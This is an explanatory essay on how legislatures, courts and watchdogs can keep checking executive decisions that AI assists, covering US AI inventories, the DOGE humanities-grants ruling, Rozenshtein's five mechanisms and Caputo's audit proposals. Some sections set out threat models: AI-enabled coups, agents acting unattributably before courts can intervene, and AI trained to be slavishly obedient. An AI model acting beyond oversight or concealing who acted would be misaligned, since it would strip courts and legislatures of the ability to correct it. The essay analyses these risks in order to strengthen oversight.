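# How legislatures, courts and watchdogs can stay able to check AI-assisted executive decisions

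## How legislatures, courts and watchdogs check an executive

The executive is the branch of government that carries out the law. It includes the president or ministers, the departments and agencies under them, the police and the armed forces. Other bodies, its overseers, exist partly to check it. Legislatures question it and control its money, courts can undo what it does unlawfully, and audit offices, inspectors general and ombudsmen examine its spending, its conduct and the complaints against it. Executives now use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise on decisions, score the people affected, draft the letters and sometimes carry the decisions out. Overseers used to questioning officials and reading files therefore also have to work out what the AI contributed. Some people argue that they can do this only if they know at least as much as the executive does. Others think that good access,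 good auditors or independence matters more.

### What each overseer can do

A legislature has the broadest powers. It can change the law under which an agency acts, cut the agency's funding or attach conditions to it, call ministers and officials to answer questions, and in many countries compel documents and testimony by subpoena, a legal order that carries a penalty for refusal. The US Constitution does not mention oversight, but Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) treats it as an implied power, which the Framers expected to resemble that of the British House of Commons, whose members investigated ministers as "grand inquisitors of the realm". A legislature rarely corrects a single case. Its main tools are general, although a member can write to an agency on behalf of a constituent.

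Courts deal with one dispute at a time, and only when somebody brings it. A judge can annul a decision, suspend it while the case is under way, or send it back for the agency to decide again. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US judges set aside agency action they find "arbitrary and capricious", but they do not normally replace it with a decision of their own.

An audit office examines spending and performance for the legislature, and an inspector general (a US office) does similar work from inside a department, reporting both to its head and to Congress. Neither has much power to order changes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations to 19 of them, 15 of which had to correct their lists of AI uses. In 2026 the inspector general for the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined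 five AI systems that help select the agency's workload. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data-quality testing, although staff told the auditors that they had run checks. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November. The auditors found these gaps by asking for documents, but it is harder to establish whether the systems pick the right cases, and the missing records don't show that either way.

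An ombudsman investigates individuals' complaints about bad administration, usually for free, and usually issues a recommendation rather than an order. The United States has no general federal ombudsman, so the offices of members of Congress do much of this work.

None of these bodies runs the executive, and under constitutional theory none should. Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, breaks the separation of powers into six prohibitions, two for each branch. The legislature, for example, may not exercise executive or judicial power. Checks and balances are a different idea, because they let one branch interfere in the work of another, which separation forbids. The US Constitution mixes the two. Sunstein adds that each prohibition rests on an empirical judgement about what an institution is likely to do well, and that none is a logical truth. A technology that changes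 what institutions can do well is therefore a reason to revisit those judgements.

In parliamentary systems, such as those of Britain, Canada and most of Europe, the government holds office because parliament supports it, and it usually has a majority there. The members who could defeat it are therefore mostly its own supporters, so the check rests more on committees, the courts, the audit office, and an opposition that can ask questions but seldom win votes. In Britain, an opposition member by convention chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which works from National Audit Office reports. British judges can quash a minister's unlawful decision but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and a government with a secure majority can respond to a defeat in court by changing the law.

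### What the executive knows and its overseers do not

The executive knows what it did, why, and on what data, while the legislatures, courts and watchdogs that check it have to find out. Political scientists call this gap information asymmetry. Part of it is specialist knowledge. A tax agency, for example, employs more people who understand tax than any legislature does. The rest is the executive's knowledge of its own conduct, which no outsider has. An overseer can hire specialists, but even they can't examine a file that nobody outside the agency knows about.

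The worry that expert officials are hard to check predates computers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces it to the sociologist Max Weber, who described trained bureaucracies as a response to new technology and complex social problems, and warned that they concentrate authority where lay people cannot follow it. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) treats the problem as one of delegation. Elected politicians hand decisions to officials but have limited resources for watching them, so they cannot be sure the officials will do what the politicians wanted. The agency may also come to know more about its subject than the politicians do.

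*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) found scholars split over whether legislators lose control when they delegate to expert officials, with each camp assuming its answer without demonstrating it. One camp assumed that officials would systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegation amounted to abdication. The other pointed to how much oversight goes on and assumed that it was enough.

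McCubbins and colleagues looked for part of the remedy in procedure. An agency that must publish a proposal, hear objections and give reasons reveals some of what it knows before it acts, and the overseer can benefit without matching its experts' knowledge. Caputo thinks this worked, but the drawback was that judges increasingly checked whether the agency had followed the steps and given plausible reasons, and seldom whether it was right. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute over emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Lawyers call this deference, which means accepting the executive's judgement in place of one's own.

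Procedure also lets a legislature share the work of oversight. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the legislature checks a sample of what agencies do for problems. In a fire alarm system, it gives citizens, firms and journalists the means to complain, and responds when they do. Responding to alarms takes a legislature far less work than patrolling, and directs its attention to problems that someone cares about.

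Elaine Kamarck argues, in a study summarised in LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, that Congress still responds when others raise problems but has grown less willing to look for them itself. But exploratory data in *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) suggest that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Both can be true, since Selin counts a wide range of actions, including symbolic ones, and Congress may take many of these while doing little advance monitoring. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein) finds that congressional oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do.

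Oversight that relies on complaints needs someone who can notice a problem. Sometimes that is an insider. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list scandals that came out because officials or soldiers spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, as part of a wider argument that AI will shift power towards the executive. More often, the person who notices is someone affected by the decision, who can complain only about what she can see.

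### One refused benefit, three roles for AI

Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit and receives a letter refusing it. AI could have played any of three roles in that refusal, and an overseer would need different evidence for each.

When AI acts as an adviser, it informs an official who then decides. Suppose an official asks a chatbot to summarise a long medical file, the summary leaves out a specialist's letter, and the official refuses the claim. Formally, the decision is entirely human. To check it, an overseer would need to see the summary, the original file, what the official asked for, and some sign of whether the official read beyond the summary. That last item matters because people tend to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, a habit known as automation bias. Much of this evidence may not be kept. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records,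 memo says*, reported US National Archives guidance that exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules. If an official can treat a summary of a claimant's file as a convenience, an appeal judge will never learn that it existed.

When AI is used as a scorer or filter, it sorts people before any official looks at their cases. A model gives every claim a risk score, and claims above a threshold go to a queue where staff demand extra proof. The woman's claim is flagged, and she misses the deadline for a document that most claimants never have to send. Her letter accurately gives the missing document as the reason but doesn't mention that a risk score led to the request. An overseer needs the score, the threshold and who set it, the data behind the model, and the version in use when her claim was scored. The overseer also needs the results for people the model did not flag,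 because nobody can tell from one file whether a filter is picking the wrong claimants. An auditor with access to the whole caseload is more likely to find that problem than a judge or an ombudsman with one complaint.

When AI is the actor, it makes the decision and carries it out. An AI agent, meaning a system that works through many steps with little human involvement, compares a claimant's records with other databases, finds her ineligible, closes the claim and sends the letter. There is no caseworker to question, so the overseer would need to see the agent's instructions and permissions, a log of each step, and the name of an official who answers for the result. Caputo uses the word scrutability for how far outsiders can understand government action, and he distinguishes being able to follow the reasons for a decision from being able to identify who is responsible for it. Even a perfect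 log may not show who is responsible. An agent can also repeat one mistake across thousands of claims before the first appeal is heard, so the overseer also needs a way to stop it.

US agencies' use of AI only borders on this last role. The Department of Veterans Affairs has hired the software firm Salesforce to supply agents that will automate benefits verification, among other things, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026). A Salesforce executive said the firm's agents at the IRS will not pay out money or make final decisions.

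### How much AI the US government uses

Federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, and the president's budget office publishes the combined inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition, updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies rated "high-impact". Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445.

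Press reports put the growth over 2024 at either 105% or about 70%. Both are correct but start from different 2024 totals. The higher figure uses officials' first count of 1,757 uses, and the lower one uses the updated list, which FedScoop noted has 2,133. Both percentages also reflect changes in what agencies reported, not only growth in use. NASA's entries went from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research uses it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

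The total also counts applications rather than decisions, so a scoring model that touches every claim an agency receives can appear as a single line. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists only 1,818 of the uses as in operation or on trial. The inventory omits defence and intelligence entirely. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify that they use ordinary commercial AI products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. Yet at a conference covered by FedScoop, a senior budget official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory is worst at recording AI's use as an adviser, which is probably the most common of the three roles.

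The high-impact label requires agencies to test an AI system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide a route of appeal. It applies when AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. The previous administration's test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which covered many systems that advise or score but fall outside the new test. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new class for those presumed high-impact but found not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that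 it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. The disability case supports her point, because an agency could truthfully say that the principal basis for the refusal was a missing document.

The federal personnel office has since advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Even within the category, Brookings found that more than 85% of the uses in operation lacked some of the risk information that the rules require. Overseers can challenge how the executive classifies its AI uses, but they start from a list that the executive wrote. In September 2026, for example, the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA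 gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Searches for newer federal documents on AI will also need to include the term "Super Intelligence". Since 29 September 2026, agencies have been under orders to use it in place of "AI" in most official communications, though the legal definition is unchanged for now, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

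### Six conditions for a working check

What would have to be true for some overseer to put the woman's refusal right, supposing it was wrong?

An overseer must be independent, which means it can reach and act on its own judgement without the executive being able to punish it, cut its resources or mislead it. A judge with life tenure is more independent than an inspector general whom the president can dismiss over an unwelcome report.

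The overseer also needs enough expertise to tell a bad decision from a good one. The most disputed question in the subject is how much expertise that takes. A demanding standard, expertise parity, requires the overseer to judge the matter at least as accurately as the executive does. A weaker standard requires it to know enough to ask for the right records and notice when they do not make sense.

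Access to information is a separate condition from expertise, though people often treat it as part of expertise. A committee that has the log but no data scientists can at least hire one, but no number of data scientists can check the refusal without access to the score, the threshold or the log.

An overseer needs enough time to examine what it receives, and it needs to finish while the harm can still be repaired. For example, a ruling in the woman's favour helps her much less if it comes after she has lost her home.

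The next condition is the power to remedy a fault by annulling the refusal, suspending the system, ordering back payment or changing the law. Auditors and most ombudsmen have little of this power and depend on others to act on their findings. But a single institution does not have to meet all the conditions, provided that the bodies pass on what they know. One can find the fault, another can draw attention to it and a third can annul the decision.

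The last condition is the will to act. A legislature can have the staff, documents and votes it needs and still do nothing, because its majority belongs to the president's party or because each member wants more oversight but would rather leave the work to a colleague. In a parliament, where the majority keeps the government in office, the members most eager to act are usually in the opposition and lack the votes.

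## The case that AI strengthens the executive unless other branches keep pace

Several legal scholars and policy researchers expect AI to make these conditions harder to meet. They think AI will strengthen the executive first, and that the executive will keep this advantage unless legislatures, courts and watchdogs adopt AI themselves and set rules for how the executive uses it. Few of them want to keep AI out of government. Some expect it to make services faster and decisions fairer, but worry about what else a president or prime minister could do with it.

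### Five mechanisms

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) sets out the argument in most detail. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer. His title refers to unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power. He describes five mechanisms, four of which would widen what a president can do, while the other would tighten the president's control over the officials who carry it out. He thinks today's AI or AI a few years away could bring about all five.

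Rozenshtein starts with emergency powers. Courts usually defer to a president who invokes an emergency, as they did over Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and the internment of Japanese Americans, so the main limit has been that emergencies were rare and came to an end. AI could remove that limit by letting foreign states attack power grids and financial systems continually. He imagines an attack that passes in 48 hours but leaves behind a surveillance system that nobody dismantles. This forecast assumes that attackers will keep an advantage over defenders who also have AI. The limit also seems to have been weak already, since by his own count more than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke.

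Complete enforcement would weaken the check that limited staff places on the executive. Agencies have never had enough people to pursue every violation, so police and prosecutors choose their cases, and Congress set harsh penalties expecting most minor offenders to escape them. Rozenshtein describes a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts enforcement action against each of them. Judges might struggle to object, because treating identical violations the same way arguably satisfies the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that complete enforcement could end civil disobedience and make bad laws harder to reform.

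Parts of such a system exist. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that supplies federal and state police, has over 60 billion images. The complete version is hypothetical, but a president who had it could detect everyone's violations and choose whose to pursue. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that cheap surveillance could allow a government to prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

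The third mechanism, control of information, affects the public support that Congress and the courts need when they confront a president. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and until now cost has limited its volume. AI makes messages almost free and can tailor them to each reader. Rozenshtein's example of actual use is a Chinese system built by the company GoLaxy. Leaked documents describe it as monitoring millions of posts a day and generating replies, and he says the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. He gives no evidence of how many people it persuaded. His American example, in which a White House system floods social media during a scandal in 2027, is a forecast.

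In national security, AI adds its own opacity to official secrecy, which the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". Congress relies on the executive for classified information, and judges already defer to the executive on military matters. Rozenshtein imagines a US military system that detects an intrusion into the electrical grid and completes a counterattack within minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from CNN. The US military does use AI in operations. Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude played a part in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting against Iran. The reports are evidence that the military used AI, but they don't show that commanders lost control of a decision or that Congress learned less because of AI.

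Rozenshtein's last mechanism is AI that applies the president's preferences throughout the bureaucracy. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and career officials have some independence because nobody can watch them all. Even the power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, at issue in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, would not let a president see what the agencies' staff were doing. Rozenshtein suggests that the White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and make officials clear their memos and decisions through it. Aides would show the president a sample of the model's decisions from time to time and correct it where those decisions differed from what the president wanted. The model would then apply the president's inferred preferences even to matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits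 and organic food labels.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the greater gain in power would come from information flowing up to the president. He expects presidents to have their own model, which would draw on classified and unclassified data and advise them directly. Most rules on federal AI are executive orders or agency directives, which a president need not obey. Some limits would remain, including the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and the law on presidential records. Congress could also make funding for the model conditional on keeping its prompts and outputs. This too is a forecast, based partly on how company chief executives have started to use AI.

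### The humanities grants

There is some evidence of the last mechanism in use. Rozenshtein points to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which in 2025 used Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to an email about deferred resignation. A later email asked employees to list their accomplishments for the week. Rozenshtein said in Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation between the two law professors recorded in December 2025, that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got in analysing those lists.

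A court case provides much better evidence. In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million, after Trump ordered agencies to end programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, two DOGE staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", with an explanation in under 120 characters. They did not define DEI for it. ChatGPT flagged an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, the agency's acting chairman testified that he did not consider that grant DEI-related, but DOGE overruled him. DOGE also put his signature on the cancellation letters.

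On 7 May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and permanently barred them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). She found that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and that there had been no "meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense (opinion extracts in SDNY Blog, *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*).

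Two people with an ordinary chatbot applied a president's preference to most of an agency's recent grants, and the senior official who disagreed could not stop them. To that extent, the case supports Rozenshtein. But DOGE could have done much the same with a keyword search, so it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from its users'. The court also managed to check the decision. McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, although her final ruling came 13 months after the letters went out and did not require the government to pay the money immediately. Much of the evidence came from the two staff, who had to answer questions under oath. If an AI agent had done the whole job, the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had fewer people to question.

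### The loss of refusal and leaks

In a later article, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Winter argue that officials check a president partly because their interests differ from the president's. The law protects officials from punishment if they refuse to break it, they may face prosecution under a later president, and they have political and moral commitments of their own. An AI system has none of these reasons to refuse, and the three expect developers to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

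Such refusals have mattered. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) reports that the leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to base audits on President Nixon's list of enemies, even though he could have fired them. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks these refusals probably prevented something worse.

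AI could also make leaks rarer. The Pentagon Papers and Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance reached the public because someone inside the government copied documents and passed them on. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so O'Keefe and colleagues fear that officials will give it their most controversial work. This would weaken fire-alarm oversight, because fewer people would be able to notice a problem.

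Even when an outsider notices, it may be unclear who acted. An AI system could hack a rival politician without revealing that it belonged to the government. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a more mundane case, where an agent raises a debt or cancels a licence and nobody can show that any officer made the decision. Agents can also finish a task before a court can stop them. The people harmed would then have to seek compensation, which is hard to get from the federal government and sometimes wouldn't help.

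But human officials also abuse power, as soldiers did at My Lai and Abu Ghraib. We can't infer from the famous refusals how often officials obey unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the human bureaucracy is far from ideal and that a president benefits from being able to carry out a programme. They leave open when the friction people cause is essential to liberty.

Developers might also be able to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is more hopeful than O'Keefe and colleagues. It expects public scrutiny to push government systems towards following the law, and does not expect them to be "slavishly loyal" by default. It still warns that leaders will press for obedience, especially in a crisis. It is also hard to specify the right behaviour when, for example, a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Rozenshtein favours work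 on "law-following AI" but told Goldsmith that it is far from obvious how to build it, and that Congress may lack the power or the will to require it.

The state is also a powerful customer. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* says that the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, including by trying to designate the company a supply-chain risk. An agency that runs an open-weight model does not need its developer's consent. So training AI to refuse is a plausible safeguard only if the executive cannot remove it or switch to another model. Every copy would then apply the same rule, which could make AI a more consistent check than people, but a badly written rule could block lawful orders across the whole government.

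### How quickly the executive is adopting AI

This matters less if governments adopt AI slowly, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that governments usually adopt software slowly and badly. Goldsmith doubted that the US government could build a presidential model within three to five years. He also doubted that a model could predict what a president wanted, citing a second US strike on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted.

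Rozenshtein replied that the test is whether a model would do better than human subordinates, who also misjudge presidents. He thought it would help least with prominent decisions like that strike, and most with obscure ones that no political appointee has time to follow. He agreed that a model controlling the whole government was unlikely soon. But an agency could already build one that scores every asylum application, and a president could then set it to refuse or admit nearly everyone. He said that even a 10% more powerful executive would be a very big deal to people who study executive power. This claim is more modest than the lecture's and easier to defend. The humanities grants fit it well, because DOGE needed only a chatbot and some spreadsheets, and an agency can start using those far sooner than a large shared system.

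Some departments also appear to want to move fast. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter had told Transportation Department staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, a department official said that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Agencies would still have to publish their proposals and hear objections, but if faster drafting produced more proposals, Congress and the public would have less time to review each one.

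O'Keefe and colleagues think the executive will stay ahead because a single hierarchy can decide to adopt a technology, while Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'" and divides along party lines. The executive also has more work for AI to do. Control of data centres and model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, is also easier to centralise than control of skilled people spread across a country. Congress's record fits the argument. The Civitas Institute notes that it has held dozens, perhaps hundreds, of hearings on AI since 2022 without passing a law imposing process checks on AI deployment. But that is a failure to agree, which better AI tools might not have prevented.

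### Proposals for keeping pace

O'Keefe and colleagues think that if AI favours the executive by default, preserving the constitutional balance may require developing AI faster for the other branches, above all the courts. Their article is a research agenda, and they mostly ask what such tools should be. They also ask whether developers could design the executive's own AI to comply automatically with court orders, answer congressional subpoenas or send live updates to committees. These last ideas concern access to the executive's records, which a judge's own AI tools can't provide. In the humanities case, the judge had such records because the plaintiffs could demand documents and testimony.

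Forethought proposes training, custom tools and technical fellowships for legislators and judges. It would also expand the Government Accountability Office's capacity to audit AI in national security, have suspicious AI behaviour flagged automatically to oversight bodies, and let national security whistleblowers speak to Congress. It considers the annual defence and intelligence bills a realistic route for these measures because Congress has to pass them. It acknowledges that some rules could slow adoption and leave a democracy weaker against foreign rivals, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

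*AI-Enabled Coups* goes further and calls for sharing access to the most capable AI. The main risk it describes is that one leader, or a few company executives, could be the only people with systems that outperform top human experts at strategy, cyberattack or weapons design. Because giving everyone such systems would also give them to criminals and hostile states, Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities among several trusted parties, including auditors and representatives of the legislature, who would monitor one another's use. Who should get access depends on the capability. Strategic advice should usually be widely available, or at least open to every political party. Cyber tools should go first to those defending critical systems, and military capabilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

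The report says that the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. But unequal access has already begun. Forethought's later policy paper says that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Adding members of Congress from both parties to the early group would be a small step towards the proposal. They would see what the executive's AI can do, but would still have to ask how the executive had used it.

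Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports democracy abroad, makes a similar argument about parliaments. In the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, he warns that governments will act with more autonomy and less oversight unless parliaments and courts invest in similar technology. He wants parliaments to adopt AI, train members and staff, and set rules for its use. A few already use AI to transcribe debates, help draft amendments and pick out themes in public submissions. These tools save time, but most do little to show what a ministry's own AI has done. Rozenshtein concedes that technical expertise does not guarantee political will, which a government's own majority may lack. Opposition members would benefit most if the tools and the staff who run them served every party.

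Parliaments in poorer countries may lack the money, infrastructure and specialists to keep pace, while their governments buy systems from abroad. De Vrieze says that Chinese companies have supplied surveillance systems to countries including Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Serbia, and that these systems have helped government agencies monitor opponents, activists and journalists with little parliamentary oversight. The executive can acquire such technology in a single contract, and parliament may not see the terms.

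## The case that audits and AI tools can make up for less expertise

An overseer that cannot hire as many specialists or buy as much AI as the executive might still keep up if the executive's decisions became easier to check. Nicholas Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, makes this case in the most detail. He argues that AI can make it easier to understand what an agency did, and that the law should reward agencies for letting qualified auditors test their systems. Judges could then rely on a sound audit without understanding the model themselves.

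### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo's argument starts with the railways. In 1871 a speeding train hit a stationary one near Boston and killed 29 passengers. Investigators found that the company "had broken no existing law". Judges and state legislators also knew too little about railways to set fair freight rates, so the states, and in 1887 Congress, created commissions of experts. This expertise made government more capable but harder for outsiders to oversee, which Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap".

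Courts coped with having less expertise by checking how an agency had reached its decision. In 1913 the Supreme Court held that judges could not revisit the railway commission's conclusions, but could check whether it had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. Congress and the courts extended this approach to the welfare and farm programmes of the 1930s, and later to environmental science, adding new steps each time and keeping the old ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recently took three years to change one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution, after processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Companies that can afford lawyers and scientists learn to use this system to their advantage, but most of the people who breathe the air can't. The procedures have become hard for outsiders to follow.

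Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has recognised that government is too complex for judges and voters to understand, but has chosen the wrong solution. He reads its recent rulings as attempts to make government simple enough for them to follow. These include *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, and *Trump v. Slaughter*, which in June 2026 gave presidents more power to dismiss the heads of agencies. A simpler government would also be less able to deal with pandemics or advanced AI. He would rather keep complex agencies and make them easier to understand. His proposal doesn't depend on the justices' motives, so readers who attribute the rulings to politics can still accept it.

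### Checking experts without matching them

The remedy builds on a method courts already use. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how judges control agencies that know more than they do. Judges make the agency give its reasons, check that it considered all the evidence in the record, and reject any better justification its lawyers thought of afterwards. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court asked whether the agency had considered the important aspects of the problem, dealt with reasonable alternatives and properly explained its change of course. A judge can answer those questions without knowing what the best safety rule would have been.

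Judges have disagreed about how much technical material they can leave to agencies. The D.C. Bar describes a long argument in the 1970s between David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, two federal appeals judges in Washington. Bazelon wanted courts to make sure that an agency's procedures were thorough enough to bring out the truth. Leventhal thought judges had to study the technical material themselves to be sure that officials had reasoned their way to a decision and were not covering for a political bargain. In 1978, in *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach, which would have let judges impose extra procedures such as cross-examination. Under that ruling, judges probably could not demand new kinds of AI records on their own initiative, so Congress would have to require them.

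A dispute in Arkansas illustrates what the method can achieve. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm, instead of nurses, to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It applied to about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Claimants who sued said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017)). In May 2018 a judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm. According to the department's website, he found that its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the new way of setting hours. He could reach that conclusion without working out how much care anybody needed.

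The department responded with an emergency rule that kept the algorithm and skipped public comment. Griffen blocked that rule too (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). He also held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two and ruled that the emergency rule had complied with his order (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the health programme paying for the care, refused to let the state go back to relying on nurses' discretion (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The claimants had stopped the algorithm without any court evaluating it. But the department could satisfy the law by publishing a better notice, and nobody had established whether the algorithm gave people the right number of hours.

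### What AI could make easier to understand

Caputo hopes AI will let overseers get closer to that kind of question. He imagines congressional staff asking an AI tool, in ordinary language, about the full record of a proposed regulation. They might ask why an agency thinks the benefits exceed the costs, and learn that the answer depends on the value it placed on a human life and how heavily it discounted future harm. The tool could then show how the conclusion changes under other assumptions. Today an aide would need days with the file, or an economist, to find that out.

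People refused a benefit usually get a form letter citing obscure criteria. AI could write each of them a letter explaining which finding led to the refusal and what evidence might reverse it. Caputo thinks existing models can do this, as long as agencies test them in each field and check the letters against the case file.

Caputo expects the largest gains where an agency applies fairly settled criteria to many people. Auditors can measure error rates across the caseload, and correcting the system changes every later decision, whereas overruling an official on appeal corrects one case and may not change how that official decides the next. AI helps less with technical rules such as air-quality limits, because it can make the evidence easier to read but can't settle scientific disputes. On questions of value, such as how many jobs to risk for lower emissions, he thinks AI should set out the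 choice and leave the decision to people who answer to voters.

### The dossier, the model-change rule and deference to audit

All this helps only if there is something to examine, so Caputo proposes that an agency add a nine-element "Model and System Dossier" to the official record whenever it relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. The agency would explain what the system does and what part people play, including whether an official reviews every output and how often officials overrule it. It would describe the system's data, including any known gaps. It would report how well the system performs for different types of cases and groups of people, and what happened when testers tried to make it fail. If the agency went ahead despite a weakness it could not fix, it would explain why. It would also include a monitoring plan that sets out how staff will notice if performance gets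 worse.

The other four elements deal with explanation and responsibility. The agency would state how fully and how reliably it can reconstruct the reasons for an individual decision. It would log each change to the system, identify the officials who answer for it, and disclose any limits that the supplier's contract places on auditors. The requirements would range from very little of this for a system that sorts incoming mail to nearly all of it for one that recommends refusing benefits. Somebody still has to decide which systems matter, and US agencies have already used the "principal basis" test to move systems out of the high-impact category.

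Canada already requires a document similar to Caputo's dossier. Federal agencies that deploy automated decision systems must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment covering rights, fairness and accountability (*Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026). Caputo's dossier would be part of the record before the court, so a claimant could challenge a decision on the grounds that the agency had tested its system badly or ignored a known fault.

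Caputo's second proposal concerns updates to AI systems. Administrative law is designed for agencies that adopt a rule on a particular date and then apply it, but staff or suppliers may retrain an AI system several times a year. Requiring public consultation on every update would make AI unusable, but with no process at all, an agency could change who gets a benefit without telling anyone. Caputo would require the agency to revise the dossier, publish a notice and explain what it expects to happen only when an update is "material". An update might be material because it moves approval rates by more than a threshold fixed in advance, changes which factors drive the results, affects some groups differently, or replaces the underlying type of model.

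He describes this as lighter than full consultation. But he also argues that an update that changes the standard in practice amends the rule, so it should go through the ordinary legal process for amending rules, which often means full consultation. He says only that the requirements should grow with the significance of the change. Agencies and claimants would probably spend years litigating where the lighter duty ends.

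Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", judges would use the dossier to check whether the agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard and had an independent auditor verify the results. If so, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, without deferring to the agency's expertise or trying to evaluate the model itself. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by complaining generally that AI is untrustworthy. Judges would be much more sceptical of an agency without a proper audit. In effect, judges would do the procedural work that Bazelon favoured and leave auditors the technical scrutiny that Leventhal wanted judges to do.

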